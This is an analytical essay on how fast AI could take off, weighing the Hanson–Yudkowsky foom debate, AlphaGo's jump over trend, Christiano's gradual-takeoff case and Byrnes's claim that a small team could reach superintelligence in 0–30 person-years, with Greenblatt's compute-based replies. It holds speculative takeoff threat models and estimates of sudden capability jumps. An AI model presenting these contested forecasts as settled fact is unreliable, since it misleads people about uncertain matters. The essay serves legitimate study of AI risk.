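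Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people should expect further fast progress after a surprising result, whatever the average time to maturity.

### Small teams and small efforts

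A small team's success may have depended on much more work than the team did itself. The table lists some of what each team received from other people, none of which is included in the person-year estimates.

| Case | Data | Hardware and software | Methods and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet | Photographs labelled by online workers | Gaming GPUs, Nvidia's CUDA software | Backpropagation, convolutional networks |
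| Go | Games from an online server | Google's chips, free Go programs to test against | Tree search, ResNet's residual blocks |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | Books, web pages, Reddit users' votes on links | Microsoft's cluster | Attention, residual connections |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics and code from the web | DeepSeek's own pretrained model | Chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's proof that the approach worked |
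| Stable Diffusion | Captioned images from the web | 256 data-centre GPUs | Earlier diffusion and compression methods |
| AlphaFold 2 | A public archive of protein structures | Google's chips | Attention, decades of work on related proteins |

CUDA let programmers use graphics chips for general calculation. Nvidia announced it in 2006 to little interest, and by the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%. A podcaster quoted in Understanding AI estimated that Nvidia was spending "many billions" on the small academic and scientific computing market. The AlexNet team had to pay only for two gaming cards to use CUDA.

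AlphaFold 2 is the most extreme example. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. If each had taken one person just a month, the total would be

170,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 14,000 person-years

This is over 200 times the generous estimate for DeepMind's own team, and many structures took far longer than a month.

A future team could also use nearly all the inputs in the table, so a forecast of that team's own effort can reasonably leave them out. But the forecast must include any input that the new method needs and nobody has made yet. Researchers who believed in neural networks in 1990 lacked such inputs and had to wait for ImageNet and the GPU.

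## Did AlphaGo's speed count as evidence for a sudden takeoff?

In October 2017, the month DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the program's rise was evidence for a sudden takeoff. He was continuing a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson that had begun on their shared blog in 2008. Both men expected AI to eventually transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether one group's system could race ahead of the rest of the world.

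### The 2008 disagreement

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of their live debate in 2011. They used "foom" to describe Yudkowsky's expectation that a single AI would become far more capable than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours. He thought a few deep insights would be enough to start the process, about ten and possibly only one or two, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions. His main example was the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's, yet humans outcompete every other animal in almost every environment. He concluded that a modest change in *architecture*, the basic design of a mind, can bring an enormous gain in ability.

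Hanson gave more weight to accumulated knowledge, skills and tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, use those to build even better ones, and so on. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools never made it radically more productive than other teams, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed any key insight. He wrote that effective tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He therefore expected many companies to improve AI together, borrowing from one another, with none far ahead.

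Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something important wrong. Hanson thought well of Cyc, a hand-entered database of facts about the world, which Yudkowsky correctly expected to fail. Yudkowsky thought a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer and expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, but progress over the next decade depended heavily on more compute. The review scores Hanson slightly ahead overall.

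### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) started from the program's simplicity. AlphaGo Zero used none of the opening sequences and tactics that Go players had worked out and taught over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that had learned from human games. If Hanson was right about the value of accumulated knowledge, a program without any should have been at a serious disadvantage.

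However, DeepMind discarded the human knowledge only late in the project. The version that beat Fan Hui had first learned from human games, and so had Master, the version that beat top professionals 60–0. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks this is common, because the first system to reach a new level is often full of makeshift parts that its developers later remove. AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary, but not that DeepMind would have found the method as quickly without them.

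Yudkowsky also pointed to DeepMind's lead, arguing that no single laboratory should get far ahead if adapting AI to each task took components from many companies. He suggested that others could not build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's TPUs, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both. DeepMind did have a large lead, but ideas moved between organisations much as Hanson had expected. DeepMind had taken one of its most valuable components, the residual block, from Microsoft's published work. After DeepMind published its own method, Facebook copied it, and David Wu then made it about fifty times more efficient.

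Finally, in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the game. Yudkowsky had expected recursive self-improvement to be the main cause of a foom. In Go, researchers had only improved and simplified a design, which suggested to him that progress could look like a foom even without self-improvement. (AlphaGo Zero's training loop improved its play, but people designed the loop and the program could not change it.) He admitted that he would have bet against such fast progress and lost money.

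Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself. But people had taken centuries to learn to play Go well. He argued that Hanson, to keep his position, would now have to assume that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. Yudkowsky wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

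### Hanson's replies

Hanson had already answered a similar claim in 2016, after the first AlphaGo results. He argued that a small, secretive team can suddenly make one product much better, but a national economy combines so many products that such jumps hardly show. If one of a thousand equally valuable products doubles in value, the total rises by only 0.1%. A Go program is like a single product, so its sudden improvement is not unusual. But Hanson argued that an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would need a range of abilities more like a nation's.

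He asked his opponents for a dataset of software projects showing that AI innovations are larger and more general than others. The histories of image recognition, Go and language models are a small start on such a dataset, and the evidence from them is mixed. AlphaGo improved in large steps inside one company, while the error rate in image recognition fell through a series of contributions from five laboratories.

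In 2017 Hanson wrote that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most useful software combines many such tools, and managing the resulting complexity is usually the hard part. The best evidence about how complex a broadly capable AI must be would therefore come from systems that are already broad, such as the human brain. He also wrote that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks far too long.

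Readers raised several objections to his 2017 reply. The best was that AlphaGo Zero had replaced other tools instead of just adding to them. Earlier game programs contained many specialised parts, and removing such parts had improved AlphaGo Zero's play. Another reader counted Go as a third or fourth data point, since the same kind of network had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games. A third pointed out that the brain is evidence of how complex a general intelligence can be, but little evidence of how simple one could be.

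Hanson responded by comparing the discovery of a powerful tool to a large terrorist attack. An attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each day without one is slight evidence that they aren't, and over a long period the evidence may cancel out. This is correct as a matter of probability, but neither side had counted the quiet periods in AI to see whether it does.

One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complex. GPT-2 and GPT-3 soon provided some evidence of this. In about 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to those two models. A standard transformer with a lot of compute could do many tasks without fine-tuning, and a year later it did them substantially better just because it was bigger.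 Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead. About a year after that comment, he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

The comparison supports Yudkowsky on architecture, since one simple design turned out to work across a wide range of tasks. It supports Hanson on human knowledge, since GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens of text, nearly all of it written by people. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's paper on PaLM 2, a later language model, credits more people for data (18) than for architecture. It gives Hanson a slight advantage on this question if language models matter more to general AI than AlphaGo Zero does, which was uncertain in 2023. Today's most capable systems grew out of language models, so that condition now holds.

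### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how surprising AlphaGo's strength was. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) compared AlphaGo with other Go programs just before the match against Lee Sedol and found that much of its advantage came from hardware. On 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, AlphaGo would have ranked only slightly above the best earlier programs. The largest version, which used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, had an Elo rating well over 3,000, compared with about 2,200 for the weakest version tested. That gap is roughly the difference between a professional and a good amateur.

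DeepMind also put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while one or two at Facebook were building a rival called darkforest. Darkforest had improved by two or three amateur grades in a few months, and another rival, Zen, had recently improved after its developers reportedly added neural networks. Brundage found that Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by one year. The frequent claim that experts thought superhuman Go was a decade away came from a few individuals' guesses rather than a proper survey.

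Paul Christiano made a similar estimate for AlphaGo Zero during a long written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021. He put earlier progress at about 200 Elo points a year and AlphaGo Zero at about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in 5 years

That would put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of the lead came from faster hardware during play, and ratings based on games between similar programs tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano first guessed five years, raised his estimate to between seven and nine, and settled on about ten.

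Nearly all of that lead came after AlphaGo first beat a professional, Fan Hui. Christiano estimates that the version that beat him was close to the long-run trend. Over the next two years, the rating rose 2,041 points, from 3,144 for that version to 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a gain that would have taken about ten years at the old rate. Go programs therefore reached professional level roughly on schedule, then improved much faster than the trend. During that period, DeepMind also increased its training compute several hundredfold.

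Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen the measure of progress in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

Ten years is the minimum AI Impacts counts as a moderate jump in its study of historical technologies. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), AI Impacts reports that it found no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump. It considers the rate of such jumps extremely low for technologies in general, but treats the question as open.

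### Crowded and neglected fields

Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but this seemed less likely as machine learning advanced. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual progress with a 2018 post that revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one. If the slightly worse one would be very valuable, people will already have invested in it. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would already transform the world. A takeoff he calls slow could therefore take only a few years and count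 as rapid by the definition used in most of these forecasts.

He explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect of other changes. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

Christiano thinks Go programs improved suddenly because so few people had been working on them. A large, well-funded laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had held the records. He expects far more people to be doing the work that leads to very powerful AI, with even more investment than language models had in 2021, and he thinks this will make large surprises rare.

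The record fits this pattern, though it contains few cases. AlexNet had a handful of rivals in its contest and, by a rough estimate, came three years early. AlphaGo Zero also had few serious rivals and came about ten years early. Leads have also shortened as investment has grown. Kokotajlo estimates that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of its rivals, whereas DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months.

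Yudkowsky replied that an early version can contain most of the technology and have almost none of the effect. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth of its transactions. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each leads to 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk and the second has grown, each by a factor of about 22,000. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

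Christiano answered that if an AI could transform itself in a day, an earlier version could have done so in a month and would have taken off first. He agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's work on improving AI progressed the way AlphaZero did. The history of Go can't settle this disagreement, because people did all the research.

### The dispute over EfficientZero

In late 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a program from an academic group, learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play per game. It was based on DeepMind's MuZero, which played better but had used at least 200 million frames. EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 times that of the best earlier method given the same amount of play.

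MuZero corrects its predictions about a game using only a few numbers, such as the score and how good each move looks. EfficientZero also compares its predicted internal description of the next screen with the one it computes when that screen appears. Each description contains hundreds of numbers, so every frame gives it much more to learn from. KataGo similarly learned more from each Go game by predicting who would own every point on the board.

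Yudkowsky said that a jump like EfficientZero's, in a line of research that DeepMind considered important, seemed to refute Christiano's view outright. By one estimate, the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to match EfficientZero. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher. But he guessed that efficiency on this test had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, so another fourfold gain wasn't a sharp break. Few people had worked on the problem, and EfficientZero largely combined two existing methods. He would have given a result like this around a 10% chance or more.

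Yudkowsky then argued that if DeepMind could overlook such a simple improvement, the final step to general AI might also come from a neglected area of research. Christiano said he would be very surprised if EfficientZero's method proved essential for something valuable, such as robotics, where much larger teams were already working.

EfficientZero can't settle the argument, because both views allow large jumps in fields where few people work. Events since 2021 fit Christiano's view better, because the largest advances have come from language models, which were already the more crowded field, and several companies have stayed within months of each other. A new paradigm could still start in a neglected field, as Byrnes expects.

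### What depended on a closed game

Go suits self-play unusually well. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed some of the reasons in a comment on Yudkowsky's post: both players can see everything, nothing happens by chance, the possible moves are known, and every game ends with a clear winner. A program can therefore produce as much perfectly accurate experience as its hardware allows.

AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of practice. Another reader estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, at two a day for sixty years. The program played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, about 110 lifetimes' worth. Yudkowsky's comparison of three days with centuries therefore mostly reflects how much faster computers can play than people. In medicine or business, each trial takes time and money, and a faster computer does not shorten it. A third reader added that nobody can work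 out facts about China from personal experience alone, so a general AI will have to learn most of what it knows from people.

These are good reasons to doubt that a general AI could discard human knowledge as AlphaGo Zero did. But the assumption Yudkowsky asked people to write down is weaker than it seemed in 2017, because more valuable work resembles Go than people realised. A program can check a proof written in Lean or run code against tests, and reasoning models learn from such checks much as AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses. These models went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 26 months. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, they were built on base models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

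Programs may also pass quickly through human level on other tasks, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Brundage found that Atari programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, their average score was about six times the human score. He suggested that human players occupy a narrow band of possible skill, which a program can cross quickly with better methods or more hardware. On tasks like these, reaching the level of a competent person gives little warning of how soon a system will be far better.

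AI research lies somewhere between Go and medicine. A program can score a new training method, but each score requires a training run. The large runs that show whether a method works at scale are slow and expensive, so an AI researcher could not practise millions of times in three days.

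## Could a small team take a new paradigm to superintelligence in 30 person-years?

Slow and expensive training runs would hold back an AI that tried to improve AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the next paradigm will hardly need them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that someone will eventually work out how the human brain learns and build AI on the same principles. Once such a system does something impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow after 0–30 person-years of research. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*, which is more than 30,000 times his upper figure.

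### What the claim includes

Byrnes estimates the calendar time at zero to two years. In the zero case, a single training run could take a system past both his starting line and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. That system wouldn't know everything, but it could learn any subject faster and more deeply than a person. If asked about cryptocurrency, which it had never encountered, it might spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand the topic better than the world's experts.

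The hardware would be modest. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, though it might take many months. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre GPU, and to finish in a couple of weeks. At 30% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to

10 chips × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ × 1.2 million seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

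This is about a tenth of what AlphaZero used to learn Go. Byrnes also says training would take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. That gives 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is still only half of AlphaZero's total.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects the system to become an excellent AI researcher at some point, but thinks this would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

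The claim depends heavily on when Byrnes starts counting. He starts once a system helps with AI research, opens up a huge new market or is visibly intelligent, at which point many people believe it leads to general AI. Shortly before that, it might resemble probabilistic programming today, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty. That field has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts, but most people ignore it. Byrnes doesn't claim that reaching his starting point is easy. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns, and in 2025 he guessed that the new paradigm was 5 to 25 years away.

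The new system also has to do something that language models can't, or few people will notice it, so the starting point rises as language models improve. AlexNet reached its starting point while still mislabelling one photograph in six. A new paradigm that outdid the language models of late 2026 would already be extremely capable, so it would have less far to go to reach superintelligence. This makes Byrnes's figure easier to believe than it was in 2025, but harder to compare with the older cases.

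### Why he expects so little work

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole cortex starts out more or less random and runs one learning procedure. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this same brain design later developed farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

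If Byrnes is right, developers would not need a separate research project for each use of AI. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and someone who wants to take up industrial design learns it with the brain they already have. A person can get much better at controlling an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within a few hours. Most forecasters assume that people or AIs will have to develop robotics software, but Byrnes thinks a sufficiently general system would already be robotics software.

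He also doesn't expect a brain-like system to stall at human level. Language models became capable quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out, as children do. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, which is how Nicaraguan Sign Language began. A language model trained on text without any grammar would never produce grammar. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence would already have kept it from using language and doing original work, so the hard problems are solved by the time the system is impressive.

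He compares this to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become far stronger. Developers could then give a human-level system more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it, and merge what the copies learned.

Byrnes considers a reply, suggested by Paul Christiano's arguments, that developers could use the same advantages earlier to make up for a weaker algorithm, which would make progress gradual. He answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If developers did get stuck, he adds, they could look for the missing trick in some 100,000 published papers on the details of the brain.

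That is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, two features of its design turned out to be lowering its strength by about 600 Elo points each, and they would have been hard to identify beforehand. But about a dozen people removed them within two years. The history of Go suggests that unexpected bottlenecks are likely and that a small team can sometimes remove them.

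### The premise about language models

Byrnes's forecast assumes that language models won't reach superintelligence first. In 2025 he wrote that they never would, whatever data, reinforcement learning or supporting software companies added. He didn't argue for this claim and said he could be wrong. His example of what language models lacked was the ability to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

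He kept this view in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). Byrnes used made-up numbers to show how much of a model's ability could come from human text. Suppose a language model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts after pretraining, and reinforcement learning (RL) raises this to 90%. RL has doubled the chance of success about ten times. But a model with random parameters might have had a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, so imitation had already doubled it about 322 times. Byrnes agrees that the last ten doublings make the difference between a useless model and a useful one.

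He drew the same contrast in mathematics. AlphaGo Zero rebuilt and surpassed centuries of Go theory in three days of self-play (Byrnes credits AlphaZero). Language models learned centuries of human mathematics by imitation, and he thinks reinforcement learning then changed that knowledge only slightly. He noted that mathematicians could follow a recent AI result with the concepts they already had, whereas a student needs years to learn a new field. He still thinks people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but he finds it hard to turn this into predictions.

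In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who said that if a much better paradigm existed, someone would have found it. He wrote that the hypothesis still had no proof despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might turn out to be short and elegant. The core of intelligence, he argued, could be equally simple and equally hard to find. The proof that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 is 17 million lines of Lean. Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, and someone may find a shorter proof. So far, though, the example fits his argument poorly, because an existing paradigm solved the problem with a very long proof.

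The proof weakens Byrnes's premise but doesn't refute it. A human mathematician guided the search, and a computer could check every step, which it can't do for a business plan. Byrnes could also say that the proof builds on existing mathematics. But he had said the limit was in figuring things out over long periods, and such a limit would likely have shown up on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. If the limit exists, it rules out much less than it seemed to in 2025.

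Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that language models lack a human ability to keep learning. One reader replied that a model might fill a database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks, and Byrnes would still say it hadn't really learned. The distinction may not matter to someone forecasting what AI can do.

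Whether people or language models discover the next paradigm matters for the prediction about a small team, though Byrnes says it hardly matters to him because he studies the dangers that come afterwards. If language models do most of the research, the remaining work could be as easy as he expects, but the group doing it would have a vast AI workforce.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Byrnes in the comments. He mainly argues that an inefficient version of any new paradigm will come before the efficient one, and that someone will run it on a large cluster. He expects a much bigger system of the same kind to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence. In that case, a company with a data centre would reach superintelligence first, and others would have some warning.

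Efficiency is also his candidate for the missing bottleneck. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts. Greenblatt puts a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, so the early version would need

1,000 × 3 × 10²³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

at a cost of about $200 million. A large AI company could afford that, but a small team could not.

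Past cases suggest very different times for removing a thousandfold inefficiency, which takes ten halvings. That would take about 13 years at the rate Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition, one halving every 16 months, and nearly seven years at the rate Ho and colleagues found for language models, one every eight months. But in Go, David Wu achieved a fiftyfold saving with KataGo in at most about three person-years of work, and two such savings would multiply to more than a thousandfold.

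Byrnes expects researchers to make the easy efficiency gains early, before anyone else is paying attention. He argues that nobody would run a year-long training if a few months of work could make it much shorter. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he adds that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on training data, so the long search for better data would be unnecessary. Cheap training runs would also let researchers test ideas faster than they can with language models.

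The older cases mostly followed the order Greenblatt expects. In Go and image recognition, the largest efficiency gains came after the method was established. The transformer is a partial exception, since it was more efficient than competing models from the start.

Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means little work. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years to get from that core to today's systems. Byrnes reasonably answers part of this objection by pointing out that much of the work on GPT-3 went into collecting text and making thousands of chips work together, neither of which his paradigm would need. Greenblatt replies that the brain looks far more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that matter for general intelligence.

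### Mixing in imitation

Developers could also combine the new method with imitation. People learn partly by copying others, and Greenblatt thinks a brain-like system would do even better if it also trained on an enormous amount of good human data. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and takeoff would be smoother.

Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder understanding. He imagines a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever Bob has said in the same situation. Alice now notices when Bob says something confusing and asks what he means, but with the device she would just repeat it and would probably understand less. Byrnes agrees that predicting what Bob would say is helpful, but he distinguishes that from imitation. He also expects any system that includes imitation to be no better than a language model. Such a system would not have crossed his starting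 line, so it would not count against his forecast.

This protects the forecast but makes it harder to test. If a hybrid outperforms language models and then improves slowly for several years, Byrnes will have been wrong about both imitation and speed. Until that happens, he can count every slow-moving hybrid as part of the old paradigm.

Byrnes offers Go as an imperfect analogy, in which language models correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this analogy supports his own view. It implies that language models will do a large share of human work before a new method overtakes the best people, and that the new method will need a year or two and vast computing resources to do so. AlphaGo's history also supports his view, since DeepMind stopped using human games only after AlphaGo was already superhuman.

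Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. This estimate covers only part of Byrnes's claim, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance of one before a very powerful superintelligence exists.

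He thinks the evidence so far counts moderately against a sudden takeoff from a small group. People who expected gradual progress predicted huge investment in earlier AI systems, while people who expected a sudden takeoff did not. He treats this as evidence of about 2 to 1 against the sudden version, so someone who had been 90% sure of it (odds of 9 to 1) should drop to about 82% (4.5 to 1).

### From skilled player to far beyond the best

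Greenblatt also put numbers on the AlphaZero analogy. He measured strength at Go in *standard deviations* above the median player. If skill follows a bell curve, about one player in 44 is at least two standard deviations above the median, and about one in 300,000 is at least 4.5 above. He takes the first as a skilled player and the second as roughly the best human. For "strongly superhuman" he adds three more, which makes 7.5. The distance to cover is

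7.5 − 2 = 5.5 standard deviations

Greenblatt then estimated how much a program improves with ten times more compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of AlphaGo Zero's first run, its Elo rose from about 2,400 (roughly the thousandth-best human) to 4,000 (somewhat better than the best human). That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations from a little under three times the compute, or more than four per tenfold increase. He lowered the estimate to 2–4 because progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. For example, DeepMind's larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels.

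If a tenfold increase in compute gains *g* standard deviations, gaining 5.5 standard deviations takes 10^(5.5 ÷ *g*) times as much compute. The last column of the table uses Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute (methods and hardware combined) grows about 15-fold a year.

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Compute needed | Years at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24-fold | 1.2 |
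| 2 | 560-fold | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 38,000-fold | 3.9 |

Greenblatt's own figure for Go is 30- to 300-fold, a narrower range that corresponds to gains of about 3.7 and 2.2. He calls 30- to 300-fold very small in some ways and "not that small" in others.

The last row uses 1.2, the gain he actually expects from AI in general around the level of top humans. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains the figure. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the SAT and the law-school admission test, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the previous model at competitive programming and on the AIME, and the steps between them were probably about tenfold increases in effective compute. AlphaGo Zero might also have gained only about one standard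 deviation per tenfold increase if it had played without searching ahead.

The post gives the estimate "huge error bars", and 38,000-fold may also be too high because Greenblatt assumes that developers use part of each tenfold increase in compute to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. Over the full 38,000-fold increase, that would give them about 150 times as many copies, each nearly three times as fast. They would need less compute if they used all of it to increase ability. Greenblatt also finds it easy to imagine a future system gaining 4–6 per tenfold increase, in which case an 8- to 24-fold increase would be enough.

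The two men's estimates are closer in years than in multiples of compute, since Byrnes's upper limit of two years falls inside the range in the table. But the multiples matter more for a small team. If a skilled-human version trained on ten H100s, a 24-fold increase would take 240 chips for the same length of time, which a small company could rent. A 38,000-fold increase would take 380,000. Better methods could reduce the number of chips needed, and none of these figures measures how much work the team would have to do. A team that already had the chips might need few extra person-years to use them.

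### Twenty separate innovations

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned whether the core of intelligence is all-or-nothing. Evolution works by small steps, and each step usually has to be useful by itself. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine about 20 innovations (a number the commenter made up), each of which makes an animal somewhat smarter. A team that had found a few of them might have an AI as capable as an unskilled person, or one that was brilliant but extremely expensive to run. Finding the rest would take a lot more work.

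Byrnes replied that a system missing any essential part would fail at the same things language models fail at, so it would become impressive only when the team had nearly finished. Another reader supported him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it in useful stages, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position.

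The objection is still a good one, because Byrnes has to assume that nearly all the parts are essential at his starting line. The commenter suggested that a few innovations might instead provide most of the ability, with the others each adding a little. That would support Byrnes's argument if the major innovations came last and weaken it if they came first.

Image recognition gives a rough idea of the cost. After AlexNet, five papers took the field to ResNet, with 19 authors between them if Szegedy is counted twice. At a year per author, that is about four person-years for each paper. If a team had 5 of the 20 innovations at the start, the other 15 would cost

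15 × 4 = 60 person-years

This is twice Byrnes's upper figure but tiny compared with millions. It leaves out everyone whose attempts failed, and in image recognition those people greatly outnumbered the successful authors. A single team would also have to spend time on its own failed attempts.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

The commenter also suggested that the range of human ability might simply be wide, so that any method takes a long time to cross it. AI Impacts has collected evidence on this for several tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from an Elo of about 800 to the human record of 2,882 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Progress was much faster in labelling photographs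 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). The table adds AI Impacts' results for draughts and for StarCraft, a computer strategy game.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
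| Labelling photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

These times are strong evidence against the idea that any program which reaches beginner level will soon beat the champion. They are weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim, because they are measured from the first program of any kind to play at beginner level. Go programs spent most of the 30 years using methods that DeepMind later replaced. Once DeepMind had the right method, one training run went from random moves to superhuman play in less than two days. Labelling photographs is the clearest case in the table of a single paradigm covering the whole range of skill, and it is also the fastest.

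Byrnes can therefore accept all five figures and say that the long ones measure how long people spent on the wrong paradigm. That is a fair reading of Go, but it leaves only two quick cases to support his forecast, both narrow tasks with clear right answers. He also starts counting when the system already outdoes language models, which puts it well up the human range, so most of the time from beginner to expert would come before that point.

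### Thirty person-years and AlphaGo's thirty-six

DeepMind's core Go team put in at most 36 person-years of work, or 26 counting from the victory over Fan Hui. The later start better matches Byrnes's starting point, because that victory was the first time the method did something older programs clearly couldn't. Counting from then also puts the total within his range.

The case resembles Byrnes's scenario in more than total effort, since a single group did most of the work and the final program learned without imitating people. It shows that a few dozen person-years can be enough to take a learning method from its first striking success to far beyond the best humans. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss Byrnes's figure on the grounds that no important technology matures with so little work.

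However, AlphaZero learned only three board games, and it could do so only because DeepMind gave it perfect simulators of them. If every field of human work needed an effort like AlphaGo's, a thousand fields would take 36,000 person-years. Byrnes expects one effort to cover them all, because the system would do the rest of the learning itself. This assumption accounts for most of the difference between his forecast and a conventional one, and the Go results can't test it. The human brain is better evidence, but it shows only that such an algorithm exists, not how many person-years it takes to get from a first impressive version to a finished one.

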